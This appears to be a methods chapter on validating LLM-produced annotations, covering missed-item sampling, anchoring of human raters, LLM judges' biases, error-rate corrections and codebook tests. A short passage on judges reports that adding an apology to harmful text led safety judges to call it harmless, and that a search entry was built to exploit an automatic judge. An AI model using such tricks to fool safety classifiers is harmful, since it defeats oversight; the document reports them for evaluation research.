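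The study suggests that polished writing may also have helped the model. When the four researchers later applied the rubric, they gave the highest average score to the model's explanations of why it had picked a passage. The raters commented that a strong explanation sometimes masked a weak code. Baltes and colleagues cite similar evidence that crowd workers flag fewer errors in confidently worded answers. Raters can avoid part of this effect by scoring the code before they read the explanation.

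Researchers can usually improve a vague criterion by replacing an adjective with something a rater can check. For example, "relevant" might become "names something that the participant says affected their well-being". This loses some of the meaning, since a code can meet the new criterion and still offer little insight. Researchers who care about insight may have to accept that raters will agree less about it, and report each rater's scores separately.

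### What raters miss when they see only what the model found

For category labels, checking only the texts that the model flagged saves raters from reading thousands of others, but it doesn't show how many the model missed. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 posts as appeals to purity and raters confirm 450 of them. Its precision is 90%, but if 3% of the other 9,500 posts also appeal to purity, it has missed 285.

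| | Appeals to purity | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
| Total | 735 | 9,265 | 10,000 |

Recall is therefore 450 / 735, or 61%. The model's labels would also put the share of purity posts at 5%, when the true share is 7.35%. Raters who check only the 500 flagged posts cannot discover either problem, however careful they are.

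They also have to read many unflagged posts. If they read 300 at random and find 9 appeals to purity, the miss rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%. Recall could then be between 46% and 75%. If they read 1,000 and find 30, the range narrows to between 53% and 69%. Finding no misses in a small sample is only weak evidence that recall is high. If 1% of the unflagged posts were misses, recall would be 83%, yet more than a third of random samples of 100 would contain no misses.

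The raters should see flagged and unflagged posts mixed together, without the model's labels. They are then coding the posts themselves, which produces a labelled dataset that needs weights because it oversamples flagged posts. For fixed categories, reviewing outputs properly therefore amounts to checking the model against a labelled dataset.

For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several models to pick out papers on text generation from 14,171 conference papers and to extract details from them. Six researchers then checked a random 120 of the rejected papers. Two of them read each paper, and both agreed with the rejection in 117 cases. Even if the other three rejections were all mistakes, the estimated share of wrong rejections would be 2.5%, with an interval from about 1% to 7%.

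The model did less well at extraction. The team wanted every result in 90 papers on how closely scores from LLM judges matched people's scores. People found an average of 13.86 such results per paper and the model found 4.31, mostly because the conversion from PDF had lost the tables. A rater who saw only the model's four or so results per paper could have confirmed them all without suspecting that about ten more were missing.

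Summaries have the same weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that the researchers had altered. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and a similar share of the omissions. If 30% of a setup's summaries were faulty and raters caught a third of those, 90% of the summaries would pass, and the setup would meet the target above. Researchers can check for this by planting faulty summaries and counting how many the raters catch. Raters will notice omissions more easily if they write down the author's stance and main reason before they see the summary.

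### How the model's answer changes people's answers

A rater who approves a suggested label might not have chosen it without seeing it first. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels listed under the quote, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the answer form. Five people labelled each quote in each of these four conditions.

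| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that a majority of people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (suggestions listed, no note about AI) |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

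The suggestions did not save time, although people who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. These people felt more confident and said they understood the task better. Their labels moved so far towards GPT-4's that its F1 score rose by 0.32, though the model had not changed. Llama 3.1's F1 score rose by 0.35 when people saw its suggestions instead. The findings about New Yorkers would also have changed, with "basing decisions on data" moving from the least common personal motivation for vaccination decisions to a tie for second most common.

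The experiment can't show which labels were better. People may well have overlooked some of the 20 labels they had to remember, and the suggestions could have reminded them. But the assisted labels are no use for testing GPT-4, because many of them came from GPT-4. Agreement among the assisted workers is also weak evidence that their labels are correct, since they all saw the same suggestions.

Model suggestions can influence experts too, although Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview with GPT-4's suggestions and another without. GPT-4's precision was 44% and its recall 58% when measured against the unassisted labels, compared with 71% and 80% against the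 assisted labels for the same interviews. Unlike the crowd workers, these experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions.

In an earlier stage, the experts had drawn up their own topic lists. The two who saw GPT-4's list had 12 topics between them, mostly after merging or deleting its suggestions, while the two who didn't had 27. This experiment was tiny, but the shift was in the same direction as in the larger one.

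### Ways to reduce anchoring

The simplest remedy is for people to record their own answers before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies what a text reveals about its speaker, did this, and the model still found examples that the annotators had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), three qualitative researchers coded sentences themselves before rating the models' codes and one another's.

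Researchers should calculate the model's score from those first answers, because people may revise them too readily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue images with and without an AI's suggestion. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and the suggestion influenced them whether or not it was closer to the truth.

Other remedies have worked less well. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, telling crowd workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested several factors with 2,784 people who checked suggested emissions figures against company reports. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. People let more errors pass when they also had to correct the ones they found, so raters should only judge the answers and leave the corrections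 to someone else. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. However, recruiting only sceptics could lead to needless rejections, and Beck and colleagues recommend recruiting a varied group and measuring their attitudes.

### What fixing the rubric in advance can prevent

If researchers write down the rubric, the sampling plan and the pass rule before scoring starts, they can't lower the target after a disappointing result or quietly drop a criterion that the model failed. Readers can also see which expectations were wrong, such as Schroeder and colleagues' preregistered prediction that suggestions would make people faster.

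A fixed rubric can still be bad, and raters can apply it leniently or let the model's answer influence them. Researchers can also tune the model to the rubric. The prompt in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* instructed the model to check its codes against the description of an "Excellent" score. That is reasonable, but a high score then partly shows that the model can write outputs that score well on the rubric. An expert who reads some outputs without the rubric may notice what it leaves out.

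Some problems appear only once raters start scoring. Suppose the model writes that supporters of immigration "argue" and that opponents "complain". Every summary could pass the rubric above even though the set as a whole is slanted. The researchers should report the result under the original rubric, add a criterion for neutral wording, revise the prompt and have raters score a fresh sample.

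## Can other models or label-free tests do the checking?

Three raters need 20 hours to score 200 summaries of the immigration posts. A second language model can score them in minutes for about $2. Many researchers now use such an LLM judge, but few check it first. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a review of text generation papers by Yang and colleagues, in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement. Researchers can also run tests that need no human labels, such as repeating the annotation to see whether the labels change.

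### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge receives the item, the annotating model's answer and the rubric, and returns a score or a verdict. For one of the summaries, the prompt would contain the post about grandparents who waited nine years for their papers, the summary, and the three criteria with their point scales. The judge might return 2 for faithfulness, 0 for completeness and 2 for clarity, with a sentence of explanation. A short program then reads the numbers and applies the pass rule.

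*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that score one answer at a time, choose between two or rank a list, and juries in which several judges vote. Some judges also receive a reference answer, which makes the job much easier because they only have to decide whether two answers match. Without one, a judge has to work out the right answer itself, which more or less means doing the annotation again. Judges in annotation projects nearly always work without one, since a researcher with a reference answer for every post wouldn't need a model.

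For fixed categories, it is simpler to have the second model label the posts without seeing the first model's labels. A model judging existing labels, like a human rater, may accept a label it would not have chosen.

### Order, length and model family

When a judge compares two answers, its choice can depend on which one comes first. Researchers can run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. Scoring answers one at a time avoids the problem if each answer gets its own request. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) cites an experiment on search results in which the relevance of earlier documents in a batch influenced the judge's verdicts on later ones.

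Many studies have also found that judges give longer answers higher scores, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found little sign of this in two small judges. Across 300 answers, their scores had correlations of 0.09 and −0.11 with answer length. People's scores rose slightly with length (0.16), so we would expect some correlation from a good judge. However, half of the answers were no longer than 77 characters, and the result may not hold for long ones.

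Judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this bias getting worse when one model has learned from the other's outputs. Balog and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a related bias in web search, where LLM judges favoured search systems that used a language model to rank the results. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with every prompt at least 96.6% of its errors were wrong answers it accepted. This may be family bias, or the judge may be lenient towards every model. The experiment can't distinguish the two because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers.

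Surface features can also mislead judges. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which adding an apology to a harmful text led safety judges to classify it as harmless. Balog and colleagues describe a search competition in which an entry built to exploit the automatic judge ranked 5th under that judge but 28th under human assessors. Researchers who keep revising a prompt until the judge's scores improve could unintentionally produce the same effect.

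### How closely do judges match people?

Whether another model can do the checking depends heavily on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models' judgements with people's on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items. GPT-4o's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.84 on whether answers followed an instruction, but −0.24, worse than chance, on the safety of chatbot conversations. People also disagreed a lot about safety, where a single person's agreement with the pooled ratings was only 0.27. On one set of chatbot replies, GPT-4o reached 0.05, while a single person reached 0.58.

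Asking the models to reason first, adding examples and paraphrasing the prompt brought no systematic improvement. All the models also agreed with people more on text written by people than on text from other models. That is a bad sign for using models as judges, because judges mostly assess model output. Newer models have replaced all 11, so the figures are out of date, but two studies from autumn 2026 also found large differences between tasks.

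Tiwari's September study used two models that run on an ordinary computer, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges. GPT-2, a very small model, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with a fixed rubric.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that got the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
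| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |
| Correlation with people on factual questions | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| The same on mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| The same on writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Disagreement among the human raters is unlikely to explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97. That is unusually high for scores of open-ended answers, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were plainly bad. Both judges date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

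Vaugrante and Hagendorff's comparison, from October, used ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the first part, the models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. For comparison, 10 to 15 people rated each sentence from 1 to 7. Combining the ten models with three prompts and four rating scales gave 120 judge designs. Across both tasks, a design's average score differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. On individual sentences, the designs were off by 0.37 points on average for sentiment, and 83% of them were off by more than half a point for toxicity.

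Changing only the scale could shift a toxicity judge's average by up to 0.93 points, mostly because judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the zero on that scale reads as "neutral" rather than as a midpoint. Scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100 worked slightly better than the two coarser ones. No model was best throughout. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale and ninth in two others. Averaging three judges based on different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by about 36%.

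In the second part, judges saw 600 difficult exam questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and the correct answers, and had to say whether each of Gemini's answers was right. They were 96.5% accurate on average. This figure could overstate their accuracy, because the reference verdict for 553 of the questions was the judges' own majority vote, and people decided only the other 47. A mistake that nearly all the judges made would have counted as correct.

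Judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of mistake. With a minimal prompt, 81% of their errors were accepting a wrong answer, compared with 52% with a long, detailed prompt. On questions where a few of the designs dissented, the share of errors that were wrong answers accepted ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The direction of the errors affects the pass rate. A judge that is 96.5% accurate will report a pass rate 3.5 points too high if it errs only by accepting wrong answers and 3.5 points too low if it errs only by rejecting right ones, so two equally accurate judges could be 7 points apart on the same outputs.

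### The argument about validity

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted model judges before properly establishing what the scores measure. Researchers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings from a public benchmark, but those ratings are often a poor standard. In one popular benchmark of news summaries, people compared five summaries at once and rated each for fluency from 1 to 5. Researchers later used those ratings to validate judges that scored one summary at a time, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and in one paper the judge was also given a different definition of fluency. These differences make a correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings hard to interpret.

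Judges also mix up criteria. For example, a summary's fluency can affect its relevance score. Researchers can test for this by rewriting some faithful summaries clumsily, without changing their content, and checking whether the faithfulness scores fall. A judge's explanations are weak evidence that it applied the rubric, because studies have mostly checked whether the explanations are coherent, not whether they reflect how the model reached its score.

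There is also a good case for judges. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, their toxicity ratings were much closer to people's than those of two widely used classifiers. The judges' averages were off by 0.16 points, while the classifiers' were 0.82 and 1.03 points too low. Balog and colleagues describe work at Microsoft Bing in which a language model matched feedback from real searchers better than hired human assessors did, though Microsoft still had trained assessors check the model's labels regularly. Judges can also spare people from reading large amounts of abusive material, as Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge.

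Their criticism of human ratings also weakens part of their case. If the ratings are inconsistent, a judge's low agreement with them isn't strong evidence against the judge. A researcher most needs to know how often this judge errs on this task, and can estimate that from careful human labels for a sample.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, the numbers are:

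| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Judge fails | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 78% of the answers, although 80% are right. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out here, but they wouldn't for a weaker model. If only 40% of the answers were right, the judge would pass 54% of all the answers (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30%).

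To get from the observed rate back to the true one, researchers use

true rate = (observed pass rate − pass rate for wrong answers) / (pass rate for right answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

which gives (0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.80. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the result falls below 0% or above 100%, the error rates are probably wrong for this set of answers.

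To measure the 90% and the 30%, people have to decide which answers in a sample are right, without seeing the judge's verdicts. A second judge can't replace them, because its own errors would distort both rates.

Suppose people check 200 random answers and find 160 right and 40 wrong, and the judge passes 144 of the right ones (90%) and 12 of the wrong ones (30%). With only 40 wrong answers, the 30% has a confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. When the judge's overall pass rate is corrected for its errors, that uncertainty alone puts the model's true accuracy anywhere between 73% and 83%.

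Because both error rates are uncertain, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 8 points, even if the judge has scored 10,000 answers. The 200 human labels alone would estimate the true rate with a margin of 5.5 points, so for a single batch of answers the correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The correction becomes useful when researchers measure the error rates once, on a large sample, and then use the judge on many batches, for instance to compare prompts. This assumes that the error rates stay the same, which is doubtful if a new annotating model belongs to the judge's family or makes subtler mistakes.

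### Judges score everything, people score a sample

The same 200 human labels would be more useful in the two-stage design that Kim proposes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. The judge scores every answer, and people rate a random subsample. The judge's scores are used to predict how people would have rated the other answers, and the human ratings are used to correct the average error of those predictions.

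In the example, people accept 144 of the 156 sampled answers that the judge passed (92.3%) and 16 of the 44 that it failed (36.4%). The judge passes 78% of all the answers, so the estimated true rate is 0.78 × 92.3% + 0.22 × 36.4% = 80%. The margin is about 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the human labels alone. Because the researchers choose the subsample themselves, the estimate stays sound even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge saves less work.

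How much it saves depends on R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions from the judge's scores. If a study would need n* human ratings without a judge, and the judge scores N answers, Kim's formula works out to

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

human ratings. For a study that would otherwise need 200, this gives:

| R² | Judge scores 400 answers | Judge scores 2,000 answers | Minimum, however many it scores |
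|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.34 (the judge above) | 160 | 137 | 132 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |

Having the judge score more answers soon stops helping, because the number of human labels, n, can't fall below n* × (1 − R²). A judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones therefore saves at most about a third of the human work.

People should rate more of the answers on which the judge is unreliable. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. Suppose 1,000 answers fall into two equal groups, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 answers from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Spreading the ratings evenly would take about 101. The gain is small, and in Kim's examples it never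 exceeds 13%. A bad split, with 150 answers from the first group and 45 from the second, takes 195 ratings to reach the same precision.

The researchers need a pilot study to estimate R², and if it comes out too high they will plan too few human ratings. Kim advises planning with a cautious value. The design also treats the human ratings as correct and assumes one rater per answer. It estimates an average, such as a pass rate, and doesn't repair individual labels. (Related methods correct regression estimates.)

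### When two models agree

Two good models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not a reliable substitute for human labels. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both are wrong on the same 150, and each is wrong on another 50 that the other gets right. They agree on 900 answers, and 150 of those are wrong.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
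| Model A right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Model A wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose two models agree on 900 of 1,000 questions, but each is only 80% accurate. Keeping only the answers they agree on would hardly help, since 150 of those 900 are wrong. Two models that were each 95% accurate and made unrelated errors would also agree on about 90% of the questions, so the agreement rate can't show which pair is more accurate.

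Disagreement is more informative. Whenever two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 10% of the questions, their average error rate is at least 5%. Agreement therefore sets an upper limit on the models' average accuracy but no useful lower limit. (Disagreement can also point to ambiguous texts, where neither answer is clearly wrong.)

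Models are likely to share errors because they learn from much the same text, and some learn from each other's outputs. Tiwari's two judges, made by different companies, correlated with each other at 0.53 but with people at only 0.28 and 0.34. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the judges agreed almost perfectly with one another about sentiment (an alpha of 0.97) and nearly as well with people (0.96). Telling these two situations apart required the human ratings. Using judges from different families, or a vote among several, removes errors that only one of them makes, but a vote between the two in the example would not remove their 150 shared mistakes.

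### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

The simplest test without labels is to run the annotation setup several times on the same texts. If two runs give different labels to 10% of the texts, the setup's average error rate is at least 5%, for the same reason as with two models. Researchers can reject an unstable setup on this evidence alone, or take a majority vote over several runs and test the result instead. Stable labels can still be wrong, as Llama-3-8B's scores were.

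Rewording the prompt tests whether the labels depend on its exact wording. The researchers write several versions with the same meaning, run them all on a few hundred unlabelled posts, and count how many labels change. They should also compare how often each label appears under each version. If the model finds appeals to purity in 8% of posts with one version and 14% with another, at least one of those figures is off by 3 points or more. The test can't show which, and choosing the version with the more convenient figure would be worse than not running the test.

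The versions of the prompt have to mean the same thing, because adding a rule about borderline cases to one of them ought to change some labels. Researchers should also look separately at the difficult texts, since an average over all texts can hide a lot of instability there. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only how detailed the judges' prompt was, 2.5% of all verdicts changed, compared with 17.5% of those on the 47 questions the judges disagreed on most.

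Labels that stay the same however the prompt is reworded may still follow the wrong definition. *What is a protest anyway?* points out that human coders would ask about an unclear definition, whereas a model can accept it without comment.

### Does the model follow the codebook?

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith propose seven tests of whether a model uses the codebook in its prompt. The first four need no human labels.

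| Test | What researchers do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal labels | Check that the model returns only labels from the codebook | It can't follow basic instructions |
| 2. Definitions | Give it a definition copied from the codebook and ask for the label | It can't find information in the prompt |
| 3. Examples | Do the same with the codebook's own examples | The same |
| 4. Order | Reverse or shuffle the categories and compare the labels | The labels depend on where a category appears |
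| 5. Exclusion rule | Add a rule such as "does not apply if the document discusses elephants", with and without a sentence about elephants in the text | It overlooks rules or reacts to irrelevant words |
| 6. Generic names | Replace "protest" and the other names with "LABEL_1" and so on | It relies on the names instead of the definitions |
| 7. Swapped names | Attach each name to a different definition | The same |

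Halterman and Keith tried the first four tests on four small open models from 2023 and 2024, using the codebook on political violence in Pakistan. Three of the models did well on the first three tests. The fourth model did so badly that the researchers dropped it. All four models changed some labels when the order of the categories changed.

Halterman and Keith then took two of the models that had done well and compared their labels with human labels in three datasets. The best F1 scores were 0.57 for political violence in Pakistan, 0.65 for protests in the United States and 0.21 for party manifesto statements, which have 142 possible labels. They had hoped for more than 0.7. A program that always gave the most common label would have scored 0.51 on the American protests. So a model can find every definition in a codebook and still apply the definitions badly to real texts.

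The last three tests help explain why. Both models often failed to apply the exclusion rule correctly, and their scores dropped when the category names were generic or swapped. Halterman and Keith also tested one model with parts of the codebook removed. Its F1 score was 0.20 with only the names and definitions left, and rose to 0.29 when the definitions were removed too. The model seems to have relied on what it already associated with words like "riot". In one of the answers Halterman and Keith read, it had labelled a protest a rally, apparently because the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, although the codebook would call the protest a demonstration.

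A model that passes the tests with one codebook may fail them with another. The model that almost always returned labels the codebook allowed for political violence broke the instructions on 45% of the manifesto statements sampled, for example by giving several labels or inventing one. Researchers should therefore run the tests with their own codebook.

Current models would probably pass the first three tests easily, so those tests are less useful for choosing between them. The exclusion and swapped-name tests are harder and check more directly whether a model follows the codebook. Halterman and Keith score them against human labels, but researchers could run a rougher version without any. They could take posts that the model marked as purity, add the elephant rule and a sentence about elephants, and see whether the label disappears. If the label remains, the model is not following the codebook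 closely enough, and there is no point in paying coders to test that setup.

### Can a label help to rebuild the text?

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff working paper with mostly financial examples, proposes a more ambitious test for cases where researchers distrust human labels. The idea is that if a label captures something important about a text, a model should be able to use the label to write similar texts.

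Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report as negative. The test then works like this:

1. The model writes 100 passages from the label, using a prompt that also describes the type of document, the topic and the length.
2. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and calculates how similar the original is to the 100 new ones on average. For the bank's passage the similarity was 0.623.
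3. To find out what similarity to expect from a correct label, the model writes another passage from the same label, and the program treats that one as the original. Repeating this many times gives a range of values.
4. The label fails if the real passage's similarity falls in the lowest 5% of that range. Here the cutoff was 0.620, so "negative" narrowly passed.

The result counts only if the model passes two other tests. First, when it labels its own 100 passages, at least 90% must get the label they were written from. Second, passages written from different labels must be clearly distinguishable. These tests detect models that write much the same text whatever the label, or that can't recognise their own negative passages.

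Hansen tried six labelling tasks on five passages with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 21 of the 30 labels passed. All five sentiment labels passed when the choices were positive, neutral or negative. With five levels of sentiment, two labels failed because the model rarely recognised the "mostly negative" passages it had written. The test also rejected a wrong label saying that the bank's passage discussed investments, but it rejected a correct one saying that a passage from an earnings call discussed technology.

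A larger trial used 200 financial news sentences that 5 to 8 people had already labelled for sentiment. The two preliminary tests succeeded for 166 of them. The results below combine Hansen's figures for sentences on which the labellers agreed fully and sentences on which they were divided.

| | Sentences | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Model's label matches the human label | 130 | 104 (80%) |
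| Model's label differs from the human label | 36 | 21 (58%) |

The test is somewhat informative, since labels that match the human ones pass more often. But it also passed more than half of the labels that people would reject, including five of the seven that contradicted a unanimous human label. Hansen argues that the people may have been wrong in such cases. One of the sentences reported restructuring costs of about €30 million, which the coders labelled neutral and the model labelled negative for investors. The model's label seems at least as reasonable. But passing the test can't settle who was right, because the same model supplied both the label and the passages that confirmed it.

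Hansen acknowledges that the test would miss a model that misreads labels and then makes the opposite mistake when writing, but considers this very unlikely. That is probably true for positive and negative sentiment, but the problem is much more likely when a construct's definition differs from everyday usage. If a codebook excludes strikes from "protest" and the model ignores that rule, it will label strikes as protests, write about strikes when asked for passages about protests, and then classify those passages as protests, so it could pass every part of the test.

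The test also has practical limits. Models may refuse to write hate speech that they can label correctly, and testing the label on each text requires hundreds of generated passages. A label that fails the test is a reason to recheck the prompt, the categories or how the texts were divided. For example, Hansen gave the model a sarcastic exchange between several Reddit users instead of a single comment, and the sentiment label failed. A person would also have struggled to say whether the exchange was positive or negative.

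## Can existing benchmarks or published results replace a new test?

Researchers may not need to run a new test if someone else has already run a good one. Existing evidence comes in four forms, which differ in how much researchers must assume to apply it to their own labels.

| Evidence | Time, cost and access | What the researchers have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A general capability benchmark, such as a test of knowledge, mathematics or coding | Minutes; scores are public | Models that do well on exam questions also apply codebooks well |
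| A benchmark of annotation tasks, such as stance or sarcasm | About an hour; scores are public, but the test items may not be | The benchmark's constructs, texts, label frequencies and prompts resemble their own |
| A published validation of the same task | A few hours of reading; the paper may leave out the prompt or model version | The codebook and texts are close enough, and they can still use the same setup |
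| A public labelled dataset on which they run their own setup | A day or two and a few dollars; some licences restrict use | The dataset's texts and definitions resemble their own, and the model has not already seen the labels |

Running a setup on public data costs little. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, labelling all 7,977 texts in the 18 public tasks cost $0.34 to $62.99 per LLM.

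### What has to match

A benchmark may share a construct's name but measure something else. Pang and Lee's popular sentiment dataset (2005) contains 10,662 snippets from film reviews. Each snippet is labelled positive or negative based on the rating of the whole review, without anyone reading the snippet to label it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models marked "light, cute and forgettable" as negative, which counted as an error because the reviewer had liked the film. A researcher who wants to know how the snippet itself sounds would probably label it negative too.

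The texts have to be similar too. Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenCSSmark* that a social scientist would hardly treat finding frames (ways of presenting an issue) in today's social media posts as the same task as finding them in newspapers from before 1950. They also cite evidence that Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, gives German texts higher toxicity scores than comparable English ones. Results can vary even within a corpus. In an earlier study of English letters from 1690 to 1784, which Tichý and colleagues used as a benchmark, small language models identified the part of speech correctly for about 92% of words, but for only 84% in a letter by a lower-class woman. The best current model reached 96% on that letter.

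Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of each label, which real corpora rarely do, and this affects precision and F1. A setup that finds 80% of purity posts and wrongly marks 4.4% of the others, as in the 400-post example, has lower precision and F1 when purity posts are rarer.

| Share of posts that appeal to purity | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced benchmark | 80% | 95% | 0.87 |
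| 10% | 80% | 67% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 80% | 15% | 0.26 |

The setup recognises purity equally well in all three rows. If a benchmark reports recall and the false-positive rate, researchers can recalculate precision for the share of purity posts they expect in their own corpus. This is much better than copying the published F1, though it assumes that the benchmark's posts are about as difficult to label as theirs.

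A published score applies to the whole annotation setup. Tichý and colleagues report that the best setup found the dictionary forms of Old English words with 98.7% accuracy. That setup included a program that compared the model's answers with a dictionary and could prompt the model to try again. Across 13 runs, the program raised accuracy by a median of 6.5 percentage points. Someone who copied only the model and the prompt should expect a lower score.

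### ContentBench: near-perfect scores on clear cases

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, introduced ContentBench, a benchmark for the kind of interpretive coding that social scientists do. Its first dataset contains 1,000 invented social media posts about academic papers. The labels are genuine praise, genuine critique, sarcastic critique, neutral query and procedural statement. Haman made the dataset in three steps:

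1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half of the posts. The prompt asked for posts that a person would easily understand but a language model would misread, for instance because it relied on keywords.
2. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 labelled each post independently. Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label.
3. Haman read the 1,000 remaining posts with their labels and looked for obvious mistakes.

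Half of the posts form a core set with 100 posts per label. The other half are all sarcastic, and Haman included only those that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had mislabelled. In one sarcastic post from the core set, the writer says they are "deeply impressed" by a study in which mindfulness raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm, and the others labelled the post as genuine praise.

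Haman tested these 59 models, nearly all cheap ones, in September 2025. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Agreement on all 1,000 posts | Agreement on the 500 hard sarcastic posts | Cost of labelling 50,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 99.8% | 100% | $5.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 100% | $1.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | $5.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.7% | 91.6% | $0.19 |
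| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 25.8% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 40.5% | 4.6% | $0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.3% | 4.2% | $0.30 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the reference labels on 79.6% of the core set. Its score on the sarcastic half isn't a fair measure, because Haman chose those posts on the basis that the model had failed on them. Haman concludes that findings that LLMs are poor at interpretive coding may no longer hold if they were based on models like GPT-3.5 Turbo. That seems right for sarcasm of this kind.

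The overall scores depend heavily on how much sarcasm the test contains. In the core set, the 59 models correctly labelled an average of 52% of sarcastic posts and 93% to 96% of posts with each of the other labels. If the other labels were equally common among the remaining posts, an average model would correctly label about 92% of posts in a corpus with 5% sarcasm, but about 78% in one with 40%.

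A score of 99.8% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures agreement with three strong models on posts that all three found clear. Researchers can't discard the borderline posts in a real corpus. If the three models made the same mistake, it became the correct answer unless Haman noticed it, and Haman could see the labels while checking the posts. The posts also follow a set pattern that pairs exaggerated praise with weak evidence, whereas recognising sarcasm on a real platform may depend on knowing the author or the earlier conversation.

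The four highest-scoring models are all from Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote half of the posts and helped to label them. Bias towards models from the same family may explain part of this result, but not all of it, because GPT-5 Nano scored poorly even though GPT-5 had the same role.

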